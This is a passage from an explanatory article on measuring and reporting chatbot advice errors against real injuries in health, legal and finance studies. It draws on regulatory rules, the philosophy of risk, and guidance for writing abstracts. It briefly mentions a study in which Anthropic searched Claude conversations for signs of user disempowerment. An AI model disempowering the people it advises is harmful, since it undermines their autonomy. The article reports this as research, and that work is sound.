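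The headline of the press release called the advice "risky". In some of the examples, other things would have to happen before anyone lost money. One question gave the annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, as £25,000, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the mistake and gave advice that could lead someone to pay in too much. To do so, a saver would need more than £20,000 to pay in that year, and the account providers would have to accept the excess.

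In a legal example, Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? warned that this could lead to a deadlock or put the customer in breach of contract. Withholding money could also persuade the builder to fix the work, and the test didn't measure which outcome is more common.

In a 2026 test of 15 personal finance questions, Which? gave five tools overall scores between 60% and 68%. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. An investor who relied on the old, lower rates would set aside too little money, but the error itself would not change the tax she owed. She would lose money only if the mistake changed what she did, for instance if she paid late or sold shares she would otherwise have kept. Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. Which? had chosen common questions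 based on search trends, but 15 are too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

Press coverage sometimes puts a flag rate next to a large potential loss. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports a test by Saturn, a financial technology firm, and states in its summary that wrong answers could cost users "tens of thousands of pounds". The 57% is a share of answers, but a reader could easily conclude that more than half of users lose such sums.

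People who report losses in a survey may not know what caused them. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Someone who followed sensible advice to buy an index fund just before the market fell could truthfully report such a loss. The woman who paid too much for her fund probably wouldn't report one, since her balance had grown by more than $38,000.

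## When a flag justifies action without proof of injury

The distinction between flagged answers and demonstrated harm can look like an excuse for doing nothing. If a company waits for a proven injury before it changes a chatbot, some users have to get hurt first. The wait may last years, because serious injuries from advice are rare, mostly go unreported and are hard to tell apart from ordinary illness.

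Demanding proof of harm also favours companies that don't look for it. Anthropic searched Claude's conversations for signs of disempowerment and published what it found. A competitor that never searched could truthfully say it knew of no such cases, and would look safer to anyone who counted only known cases.

These are good reasons to act early, but they don't show that a flagged answer has injured anyone. An estimate of future harm can be enough to justify fixing or withdrawing a system. A company that finds its chatbot telling people to take weekly methotrexate every day can correct the answer immediately, without claiming that the advice has poisoned anyone. But a company also can't claim that its chatbot causes no injuries if it hasn't looked for any.

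### A decision based on expected harm

Suppose testers confirm that a chatbot sometimes gives this wrong answer about methotrexate, and nobody has reported an injury. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each month, 20,000 people ask how to take the drug, and 1% of them get the wrong answer. One in ten of those people follows it, and one in ten of those who follow it suffers a serious injury that they would otherwise have avoided:

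20,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2 expected serious injuries a month

Even if this estimate is exactly right, about one month in seven will pass without an injury, so a clean month shows very little.

The company is considering three options. It could replace the chatbot's answers about methotrexate doses with pharmacist-checked text, which would prevent 1.8 of the two injuries. It could make the chatbot refuse all questions about methotrexate, which would prevent both injuries but also remove correct answers that prevent half an injury a month by stopping some people from guessing "daily". Or it could switch off all health advice, which causes ten serious injuries a month and prevents 20.

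To weigh injuries against the cost of a change, the company also has to put a price on severity, here $500,000 per serious injury:

net gain = (injuries prevented − protection lost) × $500,000 − cost of the change

| Option | Injuries prevented | Protection lost (injuries that good advice would have prevented) | Cost of the change | Net gain in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use checked text for doses | 1.8 | 0 | $50,000 | $850,000 |
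| Refuse methotrexate questions | 2 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $740,000 |
| Switch off all health advice | 10 | 20 | $10,000 | −$5,010,000 |

The checked text would be worth its cost even if the true number of injuries were a tenth of the estimate. The company can therefore act on the estimate, although it is far too uncertain to publish as a number of victims.

Switching off all health advice is a much harder decision, because it depends on how much good the advice does. If the advice prevented five injuries a month instead of 20, switching it off would be the best of the three options. Studies of general-purpose chatbots have not yet produced reliable estimates of how many injuries the chatbots cause or how many they prevent.

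The decision also depends on values. Some people think causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one. If the company considered causing an injury slightly more than twice as bad, switching off the advice would be a better choice than leaving it on.

### Precaution has costs too

The precautionary principle holds that people should guard against serious dangers before anyone has proved them. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein compares it to insurance, which can be worth buying even if the danger is unlikely. But every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so Sunstein argues that a consistently precautionary regulator would have to forbid them all.

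Michael Rowe makes a similar argument about chatbots in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*. Rowe writes that one in seven people in the UK now ask a chatbot for health advice instead of seeing a GP, and that a quarter of them do so because of waiting times. For that quarter, the alternative may be no advice at all. Rowe also puts diagnostic error rates in primary care at 10% to 15%, and argues that if potential error disqualifies AI, it should disqualify the existing system too.

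The GPs' error rate doesn't show that a chatbot does as well as a GP, and it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place, since a company can often correct a chatbot's answer for all its users at once. But Rowe is right that people who can't get an appointment lose something when a chatbot stops answering. The calculation should include that loss, as it does in the example.

### Malfunction reports in the United States

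US regulators already require reports about medical devices that have not hurt anyone. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, it must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The rule lists injuries and malfunctions as separate grounds, so a malfunction report does not imply that anyone was injured.

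UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, from a Texas medical university, treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence "is not remote", which is a lower bar than "likely" may suggest. It is still stricter than the "could harm a patient" test in some rating studies. If the chatbot in the methotrexate example were a medical device, its maker would probably have to report the wrong dose even if a pharmacist had caught it in time.

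It is unclear how many health chatbots are medical devices under US law. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the law excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. That exclusion does not cover advice to patients. The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026 but announced no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health as a non-diagnostic tool, but Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* argues that a manufacturer's description is not enough to avoid regulation.

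In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes judging them by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A regulator can assess both before anyone is injured. Any resulting rules will not cover chatbots that give only legal or financial advice.

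### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more strictly, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several outcomes, including death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An answer that could have killed someone but led to none of these outcomes is therefore not a serious incident. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendment left this definition unchanged.

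The Act is more flexible about cause. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident (ten if someone died). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an incident as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Researchers make the same counterfactual comparison. One of the draft's examples is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, so that a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

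The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Without this requirement, a duty to report known injuries could give providers a reason to avoid finding out about them.

These duties do not cover most chatbots. They apply to high-risk systems, which are regulated products, safety-related parts of such products, or systems for listed uses such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Answering the public's questions about health, law or money is not in itself a listed use. It is also unclear whether losing one's savings would count as serious harm to property, since the draft guidance mainly discusses damage that makes something unusable.

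Sources disagree about when incident reporting starts. The EU's official text of the amendment postpones the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* says that reporting began on 2 August 2026 for some regulated products. The sources probably disagree because the amendment did not expressly postpone the chapter that contains the reporting duty. The later dates seem more plausible, since the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet.

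Makers of medical devices that use AI are an exception, and will report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, because EU device law already covers injuries. Device law defines "serious incident" more broadly than the AI Act does. The definition, quoted by the Croatian medicines agency, HALMED, includes incidents that "might have led or might lead" to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. A total that combined reports under both laws would be hard to interpret, because only device law counts near misses as serious incidents.

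The largest chatbots come under a different part of the AI Act. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers may follow to show compliance, a near miss can oblige a provider to update its risk assessment, and data on near misses can form part of a report on a related serious incident.

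| System | Must the provider report a dangerous answer that hurt nobody? |
|---|---|
| Medical device in the US | Yes, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Medical device in the EU | Yes, if it might have led to death or serious deterioration in health |
| Other high-risk AI system in the EU | No, unless it breached fundamental-rights law |
| Advanced general-purpose model in the EU | Not on its own, but it can trigger a new risk assessment |
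| Chatbot for legal or financial questions in the US | Not under the device rules |

### Whether fewer flags mean fewer injuries

People choosing between two chatbots often have only flag rates to compare. Workplace safety specialists have long used minor events as a proxy for serious ones. In the 1930s, Heinrich used insurance data to estimate that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. If these events have the same causes, preventing the accidents without injury should also prevent major injuries.

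The proportions vary. *Quality indicators for ICU* says Heinrich's were "only an estimate" and reports that Bird later tested them on more than 1.7 million accident records. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes Bird's version of the triangle, which has ten minor injuries for each major one instead of 29. The proportions vary even more among hospitals, as the Boston and Japanese counts of medication errors show.

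The evidence for common causes is mixed. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* reports that British railways, German industry and Australian mines analyse near misses to find errors and weaknesses in their systems. This shows that near misses are useful for finding faults, but not that fewer near misses lead to fewer deaths. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites a statistical study by Marshall and colleagues that supported Heinrich's theory for accidents at work. It also cites critics who blame accidents mainly on poor management systems rather than on people's actions. Even a stable ratio of minor to serious accidents would not prove a common cause, since a factory can have steady numbers of cut fingers and explosions for unrelated reasons.

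Whether a flag on a chatbot's advice justifies action without proof of injury probably depends on the type of fault. If a chatbot invents doses when it doesn't know them, some will be harmless and others lethal, and one fix could reduce both. But adding missing reminders to see a doctor could remove thousands of flags without reducing the number of invented doses.

Suppose two chatbots each give 100,000 answers. Chatbot A has 2,000 flags, of which 20 (1%) are for dangerous doses. Chatbot B has 4,000 flags, of which 4 (0.1%) are for dangerous doses and the rest are for missing reminders. A has half as many flags as B but five times as many flags for dangerous doses.

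A chatbot with half as many flags as another causes fewer injuries from flagged answers unless each of its flags is at least twice as likely to lead to an injury. Evaluators can rule this out more easily when they compare two versions of the same chatbot with similar users, questions and graders, and count each type of fault separately. Even then, a new version could make fewer mistakes but be more persuasive, so more people act on the mistakes that remain.

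### The view that risk is itself a harm

Some philosophers think that exposing people to a risk can harm them, even if no injury follows. In an example from Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Many people would agree that Beth wronged Adam. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, goes further and holds that imposing such a risk can itself be a harm.

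Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, disagrees when risk means a frequency, such as one death per 10,000 people exposed. Adler argues that regulators have no sound basis for relying on this kind of risk, and that imposing it should be neither a tort nor a crime if those require harm. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry also objects, arguing that with full information we could tell in advance which exposed people would be injured, and that the others would then have suffered no setback to their health. According to Lex Loci (2013), a student law journal, Finkelstein replies that this matters only if bad outcomes are the only harms that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute.

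Courts generally agree with the critics. Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, and they quote Finkelstein herself as saying that there can be no tort damages without it.

If Finkelstein is right, the wrong answer about methotrexate might harm all 200 people who receive it each month. The expected number of serious injuries would still be two, and a hospital would need that number to plan its beds. A woman who takes the tablets daily and stays well may have faced the same risk as a woman whose bone marrow fails, but only the second woman needs treatment. Even on Finkelstein's view, flagged answers to a researcher's test questions would not count as harm.

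## How to report flagged answers and harm separately

The wording of a study's abstract can lead people to misread a harm figure, and later summaries can make the mistake worse. This happened with two medical studies. Most of the remedies require only a few extra words.

### Twenty answers out of 500

In April 2023, Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues asked Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, ten common patient questions about each of the 50 most prescribed drugs in the US. They compared the 500 answers with the patient information on drugs.com (*Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, 2024). Of the 484 answers they could check for accuracy, 126 (26%) conflicted with that information at least in part.

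Three of the researchers then picked 20 answers that were inaccurate, incomplete or possibly dangerous, and seven experts in medication safety rated them. According to the abstract, 42% of the 20 answers could cause mild or moderate harm, and 22% could cause severe harm or death.

But the percentages must be shares of the 140 ratings (seven experts times 20 answers), because 42% of 20 answers would be 8.4 answers. That makes 59 ratings of mild or moderate harm and 31 of severe harm or death. Those 31 could mean that all seven experts gave the severe rating to the same four answers and three of them gave it to a fifth, or that one or two experts gave it to each of the 20 answers.

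The experts rated the likelihood of harm separately, and only four of their 140 ratings (3%) were "high". So in at least 27 of the 31 cases where an expert thought an answer could cause severe harm or death, the same expert rated the likelihood of harm as medium or lower. In the full text, Andrikyan and colleagues say that the severity figures are "irrespective of the likelihood of possible harm". They left this phrase and the breakdown by likelihood out of the abstract.

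BMJ Group restored the phrase in its press release but got the figure wrong. The release states that 34% of the answers were either unlikely or not at all likely to result in harm. In the paper, 34% of the ratings were "low" and another 34% were "no harm", for a total of 68%. The release also lists the study's subjects as "People", although no patient took part.

Scimex's *Don't ditch your human GP for Dr Chatbot quite yet*, a summary for journalists, repeats the 42% and 22% figures without the likelihood figures. It also changes the "degree level education" needed to understand the answers to a medical degree. PSNet's summary of the study by Andrikyan and colleagues leaves out the harm figures and reports only accuracy, completeness and agreement with scientific consensus.

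All these accounts mention the 20 answers, but a hurried reader could still conclude that 22% of Copilot's answers about drugs might kill someone. The figure for all 500 answers would be about 0.9% if the other 480 were free of severe danger, and 22% if they were as dangerous as the chosen 20. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because the researchers picked answers that looked bad. Andrikyan and colleagues say they wanted a qualitative picture of the risks, not an estimate for all 500 answers. The 20 answers, which they published in a supplement, suit that purpose better than percentages.

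### A "number needed to harm" without patients

In December 2025, Wu and colleagues wrote in the first abstract for their NOHARM benchmark that "severe harm occurs in up to 22.2%" of cases. The 22.2% was the share of cases in which the worst model made at least one error that physicians had rated as potentially severe, and nobody had given any of the advice to a patient.

The paper also gave each model a "number needed to harm", which ranged from 4.5 for the worst model to 11.5 for the best. Doctors know this term from trials, where it means the number of people who have to receive a treatment for one additional person to be harmed:

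number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the treatment − risk without it)

If 3% of patients on a drug have a serious bleed, compared with 1% on a placebo, the number needed to harm is 1 / (0.03 − 0.01), or 50. Calculating it requires two groups of patients and a count of the injuries in each.

NOHARM's 4.5 is 1 / 0.222, which is the 22.2% in another form. The benchmark had no patients, and the calculation doesn't subtract the risk without the model. But a doctor who sees the 4.5 will probably think that the model severely injures one extra patient in every four or five.

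The reference system that recommends nothing had a "number needed to harm" of 3.5, meaning severe harm in about 28.6% of cases. Subtracting that from the worst model's 22.2% gives −6.4 percentage points, or a number needed to harm of about −16. If this were a trial result, it would mean that even the worst model saved one patient in 16 from severe harm. That conclusion would be just as unfounded, because these figures also come from ratings of imaginary care.

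In the 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues changed the abstract to say that they measured "potentially harmful errors" rather than "harm". They now warn that severe harm could result if doctors treat a model's answer as complete consultation advice. One chart caption still has the phrase "severe-tier harm". A plainer description of the original result would be that the worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22% of cases.

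### What reporting guidelines require

Medical journals use reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what authors should disclose. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) introduced one, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They had reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice and found that fewer than 40% gave basic details such as the date the questions were asked. Then 531 people voted on what the checklist should contain.

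CHART has 39 sub-items. Authors have to describe where their questions came from, who rated the answers, and whether the raters knew which chatbot had written them. They also have to report how they assessed "potentially harmful, biased, or misleading responses". CHART's official explanation, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), suggests giving the percentage of flagged answers and grading severity on a scale such as the World Health Organization's, which runs from no harm to death. CHART has no item on the likelihood of harm.

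The guideline covers studies that evaluate a chatbot's answers, but not randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time. It doesn't require authors to state that they didn't measure injuries. The separate checklist for abstracts has no item on harm, although many people read only the abstract.

Even researchers who copied the guideline's own example would contradict themselves. It describes an invented study in which ChatGPT gave correct advice on 58 of 60 cases of appendicitis. Surgeons thought one of the two wrong answers could have resulted in "considerable harm" because patients might have delayed seeking care. In the next entry, the researchers report that they "did not detect responses that may lead to" harm. The explanation includes a warning that its examples illustrate the checklist and are not models of good methodology.

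Other guidelines fill some of the gaps. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers medical studies of language models more broadly. If the assessment depends on subjective judgement, TRIPOD-LLM requires authors to report the raters' qualifications, instructions and level of agreement. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical tests of AI systems that support medical decisions. Its checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, suggests including "key safety endpoints" in the abstract. CONSORT Harms 2022 covers the reporting of injuries and side effects in randomised trials. All four are for health research, so researchers who study legal or financial advice have to adapt them.

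In the table below, "inference" marks a practice that CHART does not require but that follows from the mistakes described in this and earlier sections.

| Practice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Say where the questions came from | CHART |
| Describe the raters and their task | CHART and TRIPOD-LLM |
| Report how well the raters agreed | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Check automated measures against human ratings | TRIPOD-LLM, where applicable |
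| Name what the system is compared with | CHART and TRIPOD-LLM |
| Grade the severity of potential harm | CHART's explanation suggests it |
| Report likelihood separately from severity | Inference |
| Name the furthest step observed | Inference |
| State the unit of every percentage | Inference |
| Distinguish "not measured" from "none observed" | Inference |
| Keep projections apart from results | Inference |

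### What the researchers counted

The abstract should name the furthest step towards an injury that the researchers observed. The result is about answers if the researchers only read answers, and about intentions if volunteers said what they would do. If the abstract leaves this out, readers tend to assume that "harm" means someone was injured.

Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) largely follow this practice in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*. They put 60 questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes to five chatbots and classified 28 of the 300 answers (9.3%) as "unsafe or potentially unsafe". They state in the methods that they examined text, not clinical outcomes. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* is even more explicit, naming the chatbot's response as the unit of analysis and warning against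 reading the findings as evidence about patients.

Every percentage needs a numerator, a denominator and a unit, such as answers, conversations or users. In the first version of NOHARM, the weakest models made about 40 potentially severe errors across 100 cases. Some cases contained several of these errors, so the highest share of cases affected for any model was 22.2%, not the 40% a reader could assume. Andrikyan and colleagues' 22% is a share of ratings, though it could be misread as a share of answers.

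Researchers should also state how they chose the questions, since the choice can raise or lower the flag rate. Gu and colleagues started with 118 questions and dropped 58. Some were duplicates. Others asked for a personal dose or described a specific emergency, and the team couldn't turn them into standard questions. Real patients ask such questions, and a wrong answer to one could be especially dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use may be higher than 9.3%. Gu and colleagues published the reason for each exclusion, so readers can judge this themselves.

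The exact question that the raters answered matters too. When asked about drugs that interact with simvastatin, a cholesterol medicine, Copilot replied that there were 295 and that some interactions could be life-threatening. Andrikyan and colleagues suggest that an answer like this may count as potentially harmful because it could frighten patients into stopping their medicine. Gu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it had a "specific and plausible pathway" to a consequence such as delayed care, misuse of a medicine or a preventable injury, so frightening language alone was not enough. The two teams could therefore classify the same answer differently even if they agreed about its likely effects.

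Gu and colleagues' five reviewers agreed closely on which answers were unsafe (kappa = 0.87). Authors who use an automated grader should report its sensitivity and specificity, and say whether they measured both on the same kind of answers as in the study. If experts have checked only some of the flags, authors should count the confirmed and unconfirmed flags separately.

### Severity, likelihood and a comparison

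A common rash and a very rare death can get the same score on a single "risk" rating. Authors should report severity and likelihood separately, and preferably show how they combine. Andrikyan and colleagues could have sorted their 140 ratings into a table with three rows for severity and four columns for likelihood. Readers would then know whether any expert considered a fatal outcome likely, although the likelihoods would still be guesses.

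Combined scores also depend on weights that few readers will look up. In the revised NOHARM, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one and three times as much as a moderate one. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the model ranking stable. That is a sensible way to build a ranking, but it doesn't show that 24 mild errors hurt a patient as much as one severe error. A study that publishes such a score should also give the number of errors at each severity level.

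A comparison helps readers judge whether a rate is high. For the first version of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had ten internal medicine physicians answer 30% of the cases without AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on a safety index, and the physicians scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The study compared only written answers, so it did not measure whose patients would do better.

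If a study of injuries has no comparison group, researchers can write that an injury "followed" the advice. To write that the advice "caused" the injury, they need further evidence, such as a conversation log and a medical record that rule out other explanations.

### Whether anyone looked for injuries

"No harm was found" can describe a study that followed every user for a month or one that never contacted a user. If nobody checked for harm, the accurate wording is "harm was not measured".

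*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, covers 11 studies. Only two included planned, structured monitoring of adverse events, mainly through questionnaires or side effects that patients reported. A third described harms without planned monitoring. The review found no severe adverse events attributable to the AI systems in these three studies. Summarizing this as "11 studies found no severe harm" would be misleading, because nothing indicates that anyone checked for harm in the other eight.

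Reports of errors can be missing for the same reason. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviews six studies, none of which reported whether the AI's recommendations, the equipment or the users had made any errors. Some of the researchers probably either did not record errors or chose not to report them, since it would be surprising if all six studies had been free of errors.

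If researchers looked for harm and found none, they should report the number of people they followed and an upper limit on the rate of harm. Suppose a team follows 300 users for 30 days and none has a serious injury. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is about 1%, so the team should write, "No serious injuries observed in 300 users over 30 days (upper limit 1%)." If only 240 of the 300 answered the follow-up call, the denominator is 240 and the limit rises to 1.25%. Even that limit assumes that the 60 who didn't answer were no more likely to be injured.

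### Estimates for millions of users

Researchers often end a paper by multiplying their flag rate by a large number of users. Andrikyan and colleagues make the argument without a number. They write that patients ask so many questions about medicines that even a low probability of a harmful answer could become a substantial clinical problem. The argument is reasonable as a warning, but people can easily mistake a specific total for a finding once someone quotes it.

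A projection belongs in the discussion, with every assumption listed. It should keep the unit of the original figure. If nobody has measured uptake or the risk of injury, any estimate of injuries should be a range.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million dangerous answers a year. If between 10% and 40% of people act on them, and doing so raises the risk of injury by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, the answers cause between 100 and 4,000 injuries. A reader who sees only "up to 4,000" won't know that the upper figure is 40 times the lower one.

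### What each kind of evidence supports

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Evidence | A sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Flags from a program that nobody checked | "The program flagged 400 of 10,000 answers (4%)." |
| Expert ratings of answers | "Two pharmacists judged that 30 of 1,000 answers could cause serious harm if a patient followed them." |
| Volunteers' stated intentions | "Of 100 volunteers who read the wrong answer, 12 said they would follow it." |
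| Users' reports of what they did | "Of 200 users, 40 said they had changed a dose after asking the chatbot." |
| Injuries without a comparison group | "Three of 200 users went to hospital within 30 days. The cause is unknown." |
| One injury, with a conversation log and medical records | "The chatbot's advice probably caused this patient's overdose." |
| A randomised trial with 10,000 people per group | "Hospital admissions were 1.4% with the chatbot and 1.0% without it (difference 0.4 points, 95% interval 0.1 to 0.7)." |
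| Follow-up that found no injuries | "No serious injuries observed in 300 users over 30 days (upper limit 1%)." |
| No follow-up | "No harm was measured." |

Evidence lower in the table isn't always more useful. The trial measures the average effect of using the chatbot, but only the pharmacists' ratings identify the dangerous answers, so a company that wants to fix its chatbot may learn more from the ratings.

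### An invented abstract, rewritten

This invented abstract contains several of the mistakes described above:

> Millions of people ask chatbots about their medicines. We tested a leading chatbot on 200 questions. It harmed patients in 18% of cases (number needed to harm 5.6), and 6% of its answers were potentially lethal. With 10 million users, this chatbot is endangering 1.8 million people.

Suppose the full paper shows that pharmacists had chosen the questions because patients often get them wrong, and that no patient saw the answers. The same study could be reported like this:

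In June 2026, a chatbot answered 200 questions about medicine doses. Pharmacists had chosen questions on points where patients often make mistakes. Two other pharmacists rated the chatbot's answers and a human pharmacist's answers to the same questions, without knowing who had written them. They judged that 36 of the chatbot's answers (18%, 95% interval 13% to 24%) could harm a patient who followed them, compared with 10 of the human pharmacist's (5%). They judged the possible harm to be severe or fatal for 12 of the chatbot's answers (6%), and considered such harm likely for two of these and unlikely for ten. Agreement between the raters was good (kappa 0.71). The study involved no patients and did not measure harm. The results do not show how often patients receive or follow such answers.

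The revised version keeps the 18% and the 6% but states what they are percentages of. The comparison with a human pharmacist arguably makes the result more worrying, since the chatbot gave more than three times as many potentially harmful answers. The revised version omits the 1.8 million because that figure came from treating a share of answers to difficult questions as a share of users.

The new version is about three times as long, and a press officer may still cut it to one sentence. Authors can write that sentence themselves: "Pharmacists judged that 18% of a chatbot's answers to difficult questions about doses could harm a patient who followed them." It is short enough for a headline writer to use and doesn't claim that anyone was hurt.

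Reassuring statements need the same treatment. If the chatbot's maker responds that "10 million people have used our product safely" but learns of injuries only through an email address for complaints, the evidence supports a much weaker statement: "We have received no reports of injury, and we have not followed up our users."
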